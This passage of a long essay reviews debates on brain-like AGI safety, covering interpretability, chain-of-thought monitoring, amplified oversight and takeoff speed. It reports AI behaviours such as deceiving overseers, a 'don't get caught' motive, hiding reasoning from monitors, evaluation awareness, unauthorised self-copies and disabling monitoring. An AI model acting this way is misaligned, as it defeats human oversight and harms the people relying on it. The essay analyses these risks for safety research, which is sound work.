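Byrnes answers that an AI that learns for a long time without new human data must be trained on some test of which ideas to keep, or its mistakes will build on one another. He expects that test to be whether the ideas work, and thinks that the more the AI learns from it, the less its original character will matter. The critic could reply that developers can make good character part of the test. That seems reasonable for AIs that people still supervise and retrain, but it is harder to see how it would work for an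 AI that had spent years developing fields of knowledge its supervisors didn't understand.

### Whether safe motives have to be humanlike

The discussion so far has treated humanlike motives as the goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that people would consider such an AI's ideal world worthless, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about.

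Carlsmith accepts that an AI with enormous power and slightly wrong long-term goals would be a disaster, whether those goals were humanlike or alien. But he doesn't think developers should build AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as deceiving their overseers or escaping their control. The refusal applies to the action itself, just as an honest person won't tell a lie even to prevent several others. Two AIs with rather different ideas of honesty could both be safe, as long as each refused in the cases that actually came up.

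He compares this with image-recognition software. It processes images differently from the way people do, and someone can deliberately fool it with pictures that would not fool a person. It can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in its training.

Carlsmith warns that an AI with a long-term goal might search for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. Strange motives are also harder to predict than familiar ones, and developers need to predict correctly the first time an AI has a real chance to do serious damage. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to restrain AIs smarter than people, and would want to stop doing so as soon as possible.

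Carlsmith's argument was about AIs made with current methods, and he is optimistic partly because pretraining gives an AI concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A brain-like AGI would also learn these concepts by watching and reading, but they wouldn't guide its choices until its rewards made them. Byrnes agrees with Carlsmith that a powerful AI could care about its own conduct as well as about results. The argument therefore lowers the standard for a brain-like AGI from sharing human values to reliably refusing a list of actions. It doesn't provide a way to meet that standard, because "refuse to deceive" and "refuse to deceive when someone might notice" would earn almost the same rewards.

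William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose making AIs averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on controlling everything, so people could secure its cooperation with a small payment. A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes* reports that in one of their examples, this reduces the payment needed from 2% of the universe to $1.99. Few people have preferences like that, and the AI wouldn't need to care about anyone. Byrnes objects that refusing to rebel can also be a gamble. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and another company's rogue AI will destroy everything unless people follow this AI's honest advice. If the AI thinks people are less than 50% likely to listen, rebelling is the safer choice.

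Even humanlike motives have a poor record. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader cited the Belgian Congo, the First World War and factory farming, and argued that people are kind mainly where incentives make them so. Byrnes replied with the example of a retired nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter and knows that nobody will ever find out how she behaves. He predicted that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. The reader accepted that parents love their children but noted that many people neglect their dying parents.

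Both could be right. Most people care about someone for that person's own sake, and many of them have also taken part in cruelty towards strangers, enemies and animals. Byrnes concedes that an AI could lack the ruthlessness he predicts and still be callous and cruel towards people. He also observes that Stalin gained control of 200 million people with only human intelligence.

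## Whether people could understand it better than a language model

A badly chosen reward function would be less dangerous if overseers could see what a brain-like AGI wanted before it acted. When McCaleb complains that LLMs are alien mathematical objects, he assumes that a more brain-like system would be easier to interpret. A commenter objected that evolution never selected brains for being easy to interpret. Byrnes replied that the people who designed artificial networks hadn't aimed for that either, and that he didn't know which would be easier to interpret if a brain and a network held the same information.

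### What people could read

The reward function would probably be the most readable part of a brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects a good one to look like ordinary program code. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines. A safety team could check a program of that length line by line. When developers train an LLM on human feedback, the reward usually comes from another trained network, which nobody can check that way. The advantage is smaller for RL on checkable tasks, because the LLM's reward then also comes from ordinary code.

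Overseers who read the reward function would find gaps in it, such as a rule that lets a Tetris program avoid losing by pausing forever. To find out what the AI had learned to want, they would need the value function instead, which is a separate part of the brain-like design.

Suppose a brain-like AGI runs a company and discovers a fault in its product. It considers telling the customers, which its value function rates at 3, and then keeping quiet, which gets 7. An overseer watching the ratings could see that the AI was leaning towards keeping quiet before it acted. Engineers would also know what some of the smaller predictors forecast, because they would have chosen what each one learned to predict. A pretrained LLM has no separate part that rates its plans, so an overseer would have no equally obvious place to look.

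Keeping the world model separate from the planner could also help. Engineers might show the AI forged documents saying that the auditors had gone home, and check whether the rating for keeping quiet went up. If it did, they would have evidence of a "don't get caught" motive that good behaviour would otherwise hide. But the AI might recognise the forgery, and the test only works if the engineers can tell which thought a rating belongs to.

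### What would stay hidden

Reading the AI's thoughts would be hard, because they are patterns in a world model that the AI would learn from scratch, with no parts named by engineers. MuZero already has this problem. Its builders trained its model's internal states only to predict rewards, values and good moves, so nothing requires those states to resemble a board. Someone who inspects the program in the middle of a chess game can easily read its value estimate, but not the long list of numbers that makes up the internal state. A model of companies, laws and people would be vastly larger.

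An LLM's internal states have no labels either, but its inputs and outputs are words, so researchers can study which words a given part makes more likely. A brain-like AGI that read and spoke would provide some of the same clues, though much of its thinking might concern images, movements or plans that it never put into words.

Its world model would also keep changing. Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded how neurons in the smell-processing cortex of mice responded to the same odours over several weeks. They trained a simple program on the first day's activity to identify the odours, but on activity recorded 32 days later it did little better than chance. An overseer's tool for detecting deceptive thoughts could go out of date in the same way.

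A brain-like AGI would be easier to study than a mouse, because engineers could record every change to it and retrain their interpretability tools each week. But retraining requires examples with known answers, which are easy to produce for detecting odours and very hard to produce for detecting secret plans. Overseers of an LLM mostly avoid this problem if its weights stay fixed between training runs.

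### Brain-inspired systems tested so far

Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has built software called Monty, which copies what he thinks the neocortex does. Monty consists of semi-independent learning modules modelled on cortical columns. Each module follows a sensor as it moves over an object and records which features it found at which locations. The modules then exchange messages in a common format to jointly identify the object. Because each module stores features by location, a researcher can plot what it has learned about a mug and see the mug's shape.

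In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Niels Leadholm and colleagues (2025) tested how well Monty could recognise 77 simulated household objects and work out which way each was facing. They reported that Monty learned faster and with less computation than a vision transformer, a standard image-recognition network. These tests measured perception, not how well people could predict Monty's behaviour by looking inside it. Hawkins believes that the cortex stores abstract ideas in the same spatial way as objects. If he is right, Monty's readability might extend to concepts such as debt or loyalty, but tests on household objects can't show whether it does.

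*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), by Adrian Kosowski and colleagues at the company Pathway, describes a system closer to an LLM. It is a language model built as a network of neurons that interact locally. Its short-term memory is held in connections that strengthen when the neurons they link are active together, as many neuroscientists think happens in the brain. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it performed about as well as GPT-2-type networks of the same size trained on the same data. Only a small share of its neurons were active at any moment, and the researchers found individual connections that strengthened whenever the text mentioned a particular concept.

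The Dragon Hatchling is better evidence than Monty that a brain-inspired design can be readable while doing something commercially useful. But it learns by predicting text, so it is an LLM with an unusual architecture, and it lacks the innate drives and planner that Byrnes describes. If its design keeps working at larger sizes, LLM developers could adopt it. Readable units are also a smaller advantage than they seemed in 2025, because researchers have since found them in ordinary LLMs.

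### An LLM's written reasoning

The easiest way to find out why an LLM did something is to read its chain of thought. This works best when the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task, just as a person who can multiply large numbers only on paper has to leave a record of the calculation. If the model can do the task without writing, its chain of thought may not show how it did it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how training affects people's ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. It uses two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without writing anything out and how well it controls what it writes. A model with good control could keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. Better pretraining and some changes to the network's design improved unwritten reasoning, while RL and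 training on text produced by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

Released models are already becoming harder to monitor. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki had also co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well people could monitor their models. According to Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that Anthropic's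 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

An LLM's chain of thought is useful evidence about its reasoning, but it is an incomplete record and is getting less complete. LLMs are still easier to understand in this respect than a brain-like AGI, which wouldn't produce written reasoning unless someone added that ability. Developers could train a brain-like AGI to narrate its thoughts, but they would then have to work out whether the narration was true.

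### An LLM's neurons

Researchers could instead look inside the network. Each neuron in an LLM computes a single number, a, from its inputs and adds a × w to the network's running state, where w is a pattern that stays fixed after training. If researchers knew what made each neuron fire and what its pattern did, they could begin to follow the computation directly.

For years most researchers thought that understanding the inside of a neural network was hopeless. The best-known example of the difficulty was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons weren't a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second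 network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first one's activity in a larger number of units, each closer to a single concept. In one small model they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such units.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find some of the original examples. The essay returns to an early image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks that when a neuron seems to do several jobs, those jobs have usually grown out of one another. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding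 to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A neuron's number can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% weren't yet understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and methods, so comparing their results doesn't show how fast the field is improving. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses are included.

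Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the units of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

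A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something, because it is easy to invent a story about what a neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with guesses based on the description alone. This restored 73% of the performance that could be restored.

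#### From neurons to whole models

Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while increasing prediction error by only 2.9%. That would make the computation much easier to follow, since people could ignore most of it. But in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out that these figures came from one model and left out a part of it that is always switched on. Including that part and applying the same rule raised the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

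The reply then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone could understand each of those neurons without understanding what they do together.

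The connections between readable parts can also be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines connections that look important but are useless or harmful to the model's work. Two parts that are never active at the same time can still have a strong connection, because the network has to pass a lot of information through a narrow channel. A wiring diagram would include many such connections, so researchers need a way to tell them from the useful ones.

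Readable neurons have already proved useful for safety work on open models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model. They also used neurons to show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem only to hide it. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained for the purpose.

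Anthropic already uses internal readings to judge its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews a test transcript, and a judge scores how far a given state of mind influenced what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's scored at least 6 out of 10 for the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. A model might leave this kind of thought out of its written reasoning, so detecting it at all is a considerable achievement. But cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

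McCaleb's premise that LLMs are hopelessly opaque is therefore out of date. Researchers can describe most of the neurons they examine and can sometimes detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. They still can't work out a large model's goals from its internals. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason.

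The findings about neurons might also support the case for brain-like AGI. If networks trained in very different ways tend to develop neurons that are easy to interpret, an artificial cortex might develop them too. That would make it easier to understand than its critics fear, but not easier than an LLM.

### Whether neuroscience would help

Neuroscientists still can't explain most of what even a well-studied part of the cortex does. This weakens the argument supporters of brain-like AI could make that they would have all of neuroscience to draw on. Neuroscientists are held back partly by poor data, which would not be a problem with an artificial brain because engineers could record every unit exactly. A well-known experiment tested whether perfect data would be enough.

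In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip design used in several early home computers and games consoles. Engineers completely understand the chip, which has about 3,500 transistors, so the researchers knew what a good explanation would look like. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

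They began by disabling one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to small parts of the brain. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for another 1,560. Disabling any of the rest affected some games and not others. Each transistor does some simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on that job when another didn't. A careless researcher might have concluded instead that some transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong.

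Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at a certain angle, but this did little to explain what those transistors were for. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the wiring and in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but nothing that would have led anyone to the chip's actual organisation, in which a few basic components exchange data according to stored instructions.

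"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", which tested neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 chip, acknowledges that a chip isn't a brain. Engineers designed the 6502 so that almost every part has a precise use, whereas a brain learns and can usually survive the loss of a neuron. Methods that fail on one might therefore work on the other. An LLM is a better test in this respect because it is also shaped by learning, and studying single units has worked much better in LLMs than it did in the chip. The experiment still shows that complete recordings of a system don't explain it by themselves.

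More recent work suggests that the same mistakes are common in AI research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran very many comparisons without allowing for chance. The paper argues that several popular interpretability methods fail in a similar way, since they can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random and which therefore haven't learned anything. It recommends that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

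Mineault and colleagues use an old distinction in neuroscience between the task a brain is solving, the method and internal representations it uses, and how its cells carry out that method. For a brain-like AGI, the reward code would help identify the task, and complete recordings would help show how the cells work. Overseers would mostly need to know the method and representations, for example which pattern stands for "the auditor" and what the AI plans to do about the auditor. Tsao's search for the brain's code is meant to fill this gap. Until it succeeds, LLM researchers have the better tools and a system to try them on, which supporters of brain-like AGI lack.

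### Checking an agent that keeps learning

Developers hope to use AI to supervise AI, an approach known as amplified oversight. A weaker but trusted AI checks the work of a stronger one. The weaker AI doesn't have to be as quick or as clever, because it can take longer over each decision, work in a team, and look at only a small sample. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives three reasons to think this won't work for brain-like AGI.

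He thinks today's LLMs are trustworthy enough to serve as the checker but not competent enough to make a large difference. A more competent checker would probably have to be a brain-like AGI too, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy.

Checking only a sample of an agent's decisions may also fail. Suppose an agent has spent six months planning a new company, and each decision builds on what it has learned about the suppliers, the customers and the quirks of the market. A checker that looks at one decision in a thousand hasn't learned any of this, and might have to repeat most of the six months' work to judge whether that decision is sensible. Byrnes concludes that checking 0.1% of the decisions would be hardly any easier than checking all of them.

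If the checker instead learned alongside the agent, Byrnes thinks any learning that shifted the agent's motives could shift the checker's too. He would trust the checker less the longer it worked.

The best reply is that a checker doesn't have to judge whether a decision is good for the business. Financial auditors rarely know enough to run the companies they inspect, but they can still check where the money went and whether the receipts are real. An AI checker could look for false statements, hidden accounts, unauthorised copies of the agent and attempts to switch off monitoring, most of which it could recognise without six months of market research. Human auditors miss some frauds, and a superintelligence could presumably design one that no auditor would recognise, so the reply works best for the early, weaker systems.

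Auditors can also check software in ways they can't check a person. Engineers could save a copy of the agent every week and give this week's and last week's copies the same decision. If the two disagreed, the checker would have only a week's learning to investigate. In a brain-like AGI, the checker could also compare how the two copies' value functions rate plans and look for plans that had suddenly become attractive. To limit the corruption that Byrnes fears, developers could regularly replace the checker with a fresh copy of the original checker, which would study the records briefly and then be retired.

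These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it. A motive could change too gradually for weekly comparisons to show it, and last week's copy might already be untrustworthy. The fresh checker also has to be trustworthy to begin with, so Byrnes's first objection still stands if only a brain-like AGI is competent enough to do the checking.

LLM agents currently avoid the worst of this problem because what they learn on a task goes mostly into notes and other text that a checker can read. They would lose that advantage if developers got them to learn continually by changing their weights, as a brain-like AGI would. Either kind of agent would be easier to oversee if its owner stopped it every few weeks for inspection and discarded whatever the inspectors couldn't understand, but this would remove some of the knowledge that made the agent worth running for six months.

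## Whether it would arrive gradually or suddenly

Inspecting a brain-like AGI every few weeks would do little good if it became superintelligent between inspections. Researchers call the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence "takeoff". Some expect takeoff to last years for a brain-like AI, while Byrnes thinks it could take less than a week.

### The hope for a slow arrival

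People take about twenty years to grow up, and a brain-like AI might also have to learn slowly from experience, making many visible mistakes along the way. Seth Herd, a safety researcher who worked for a long time in a lab that built detailed models of the cortex, hopes such systems would "learn badly before they learn well". He thinks watching a clumsy machine teach itself might make the risk feel real to people, since most think hard about a danger only when it is immediate and obvious.

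Herd expects that reproducing the way the cortex learns would take a lot of experimentation. He also doubts that the method would be vastly more efficient than an LLM on a computer, because engineers designed LLMs for the chips that run them, while the cortex evolved in living tissue, where each cell works mostly with nearby signals. He hopes a brain-like AGI would share some of the limits of human thought. If Byrnes is right about the speed, however, Herd thinks people might do better to build AGI from LLM agents with added memory, which could start below human level and improve slowly.

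Yann LeCun also expects gradual progress. He considers LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so his forecast covers other kinds of AI too. In Seoul in October, he said that AI develops step by step across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers couldn't suddenly appear and rule humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, adds that LeCun wants robots to predict their next action as people do, so that they can do tasks they weren't trained for.

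If LeCun gets those robots, his reason for expecting gradual progress weakens. AI has advanced field by field because people have had to adapt it to each field. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that work to disappear. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot also gets much better within hours, without a research project first. An AI with that ability could advance in many fields at once.

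### Byrnes's case for a sudden one

Byrnes expects long, hard research before a brain-like AI first does something impressive that LLMs can't, and in 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away. After that first impressive result, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about LLMs, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also Byrnes's upper limit for how long this stage would last. At the lower limit, an AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within a week, during a single training run.

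Byrnes expects brain-like AI to train from random settings to adult human level in a couple of weeks, rather than the years a person takes, because a computer can run faster than a brain and learn from many experiences in parallel. He assumes a speedup of more than 100 times. A speedup of exactly 100 would compress twenty years of human development into about ten weeks, so a two-week run needs a speedup closer to 500. Even ten weeks would leave little time to observe the AI as it develops.

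Byrnes replies to Herd that the bad learning is happening now, in small demonstrations that few people notice. Researchers are already trying to make brain-inspired methods run well on ordinary chips, and Byrnes expects most of that work to be done by the time one of these methods beats LLMs at something important.

Byrnes also expects no long period of public use before superintelligence. He told Liron that he expects "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss". If the AI needs little hardware, its makers won't have to sell early versions to pay for more of it. An engineer could spend a month making the AI much better instead of preparing a product. Safety or ethical worries might delay a release further. Byrnes therefore thinks superintelligence could arrive while the developers are still testing, in a world much like today's.

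Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a simple formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that recalcitrance will rise, but that automated AI researchers will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance would be low once somebody had the right method, so the fast takeoff he describes doesn't depend on the AI redesigning itself.

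### Why imitation matters

This forecast holds only if most of the difficulty comes before the AI is useful. Byrnes thinks it does, because a brain-like AGI lacks the LLM's shortcut of copying human-level answers from people who had already worked them out. Copying makes an LLM useful early, but it helps much less once the model reaches the edge of what people know, so LLMs spend a long time being useful without being superintelligent.

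A brain-like AGI would have to build up its own understanding. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but after that, more training and very little new research can make it far better than any human, because its method doesn't depend on human examples. Byrnes expects the same of a machine that can work its way up to human understanding of the world.

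People can learn without examples to copy. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language can create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

Progress in LLMs could also make a brain-like takeoff look more sudden. A new kind of AI will get little attention or money until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do more every month. The more they can do, the closer a brain-like AI will be to superintelligence when it first does something they can't. Some of the suddenness would therefore come from people overlooking weaker versions that already existed. Safety researchers could study those versions if they knew which ones mattered.

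Byrnes lists several ways to improve a humanlike AI once it works, including more neurons, higher speed, greater curiosity, and copies that share what they learn. A common objection, which he associates with Christiano, is that engineers would use these advantages early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. A poor learner that ran very fast in a million copies might then be useful for years. Byrnes replies that this would require an obstacle that allows impressive work but prevents superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If developers got stuck, they could look for the missing trick in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

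### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt thinks inefficiency would slow the progress of brain-like AI. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat people at some tasks. Developers would need time to find algorithms as efficient as the brain's, and until then they could improve their results only as fast as they could obtain more chips. He expects somebody with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

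He doesn't think a simple core idea would make development quick. A 30-page guide could explain much of what makes a modern LLM work, but researchers still needed years to get from the basic idea to today's models. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early brain-like systems with LLMs, or to train those systems on a huge amount of human text. The brain may not learn that way, but engineers don't have to copy this limitation. The resulting systems would become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and would improve more smoothly from there.

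Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. Suppose a module installed in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. Byrnes thinks this would hinder her learning. Predicting what Bob would say is useful, but a brain-like AGI could already do that.

Greenblatt's idea of imitation is broader than copying. LLMs trained on ordinary computer code get better at many other tasks, so they do more than repeat the code, and people also pick up a lot from others without noticing. He thinks it hardly matters whether this is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data help the AI improve steadily through the human range.

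Another defence for Byrnes is that his forecast covers only the period between beating LLMs and reaching superintelligence, so a hybrid that does no better than an LLM doesn't count against it. This is consistent, but it makes the forecast hard to test in advance, because any modest early success can be attributed to the LLM half of the system.

### What Go suggests about the distance

Greenblatt tested the AlphaZero comparison with a rough calculation. He measures skill in standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone 4 above ranks 63rd, and someone 5 above would be slightly better than the best person. For Go, he assumes 100,000 to 1 million players, which puts a skilled player at about 2, the best human at about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. A program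 therefore has to gain 5.5 standard deviations to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

If ten times more computation brings a gain of k standard deviations, the program needs 10^(5.5/k) times more to cover the distance. The answer depends heavily on k:

| Gain per tenfold increase | Where the figure comes from | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | High end of Greenblatt's estimate for Go | 24 times |
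| 2 | Low end of his estimate for Go | 560 times |
| 1.2 | What he expects when AIs match top humans | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt puts the range for Go at roughly 30 to 300 times, based on AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about that of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained 1.9 standard deviations with less than three times the computation, or slightly over 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt allows for slower progress because a single run can make improvement look easier than it is. The final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings.

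The 1.2 comes mainly from LLMs. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt notes that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation each on programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt gives the 1.2 figure "huge error bars" and assumes that developers use part of each tenfold gain in effective compute to run three times as many copies, 1.25 times as fast. Developers might gain more skill if they used the whole gain to make the models more capable.

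The Go figures may be the better guide for a brain-like AGI. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples and searched through possible moves before playing, and a brain-like AGI would also plan. Greenblatt thinks the gain in Go might fall to about 1 without that search. But a Go program can play millions of perfectly simulated games. An AI learning to run a company has no such simulator, so real customers and suppliers would slow it down.

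How long the improvement would take depends on how much computing power the first skilled version needs, so neither set of figures gives a length of time. If that version fills a large data centre, improving it 38,000-fold would take years of better chips and algorithms. If, as Byrnes guesses, it needs about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, a large AI company could supply 38,000 times more almost at once. Greenblatt accepts that scaling up could be quick if data centres built for LLMs were available. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about how much hardware the first version would use.

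He also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human ability. Byrnes replies that the older Go programs correspond to LLMs, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new kind of AI. But Greenblatt notes that, on this analogy, LLMs would first automate a good deal of human work, and then a new kind of AI would need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people. That would be fast, but it wouldn't be a small team taking the world by surprise.

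### Whether evolution's steps would slow engineers down

Another commenter argued that the brain's methods must have accumulated through many separately useful steps, because evolution keeps small changes that are useful straight away and could never have produced a design that worked only when complete. Engineers who rediscovered only some of these methods should therefore get a partly capable AI. The commenter admitted that one step might still have supplied most of the benefit.

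Engineers might not follow evolution's order, however. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that each worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rats might also have all the important learning methods already. If so, the evolution from rats to humans solved problems such as supplying blood to a larger brain, which an engineer could skip by buying more chips. Byrnes similarly points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people have built rockets.

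Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. He thinks the early versions would be less capable than LLMs, and that the remaining pieces would take at most 30 person-years to add. The commenter then asked why the hard part should come so early. If the brain uses twenty separate innovations, each difficult to discover, twelve of them might produce an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and finding the other eight could take a long time.

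Byrnes's idea of a simple core doesn't rule this out, since the genome has room for twenty innovations. The evolution argument makes his limit of 30 person-years look too confident, but it doesn't establish a slow takeoff, because engineers copying a finished brain might not find the pieces in an order where each one helps on its own.

### What the history of LLMs suggests

A sudden leap would require a very valuable method to go undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes admits that this is rare when there is so much money to be made, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come earlier. In a milder example from AI, the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

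Takeoff depends more on what happens after such a discovery. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes contrasts two views. On the first, researchers who adopt a method soon get close to the best it can do with their hardware and data. On the second, they spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that together make the method many times more efficient. The second view would strengthen Greenblatt's case, and the usual figures for LLMs seem to support that view. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months.

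In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations they tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others from the literature contributed less than another tenfold. Byrnes uses their results to argue that much of the apparent progress came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with training data, two changes that matter more as models grow. If an old change helps a large model ten times as much as a small one, simply building larger models looks like a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

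Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer. He attributes about a threefold gain to "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parts for each input. He credits five smaller changes with a combined gain of less than 1.5-fold, and allows another twofold for anything those figures leave out. Together, these factors multiply to about nine.

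Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and fitting the software more closely to the hardware for 2.5. On that guess, better algorithms and the closer fit to hardware together made training only 12.5 times more efficient in seven years.

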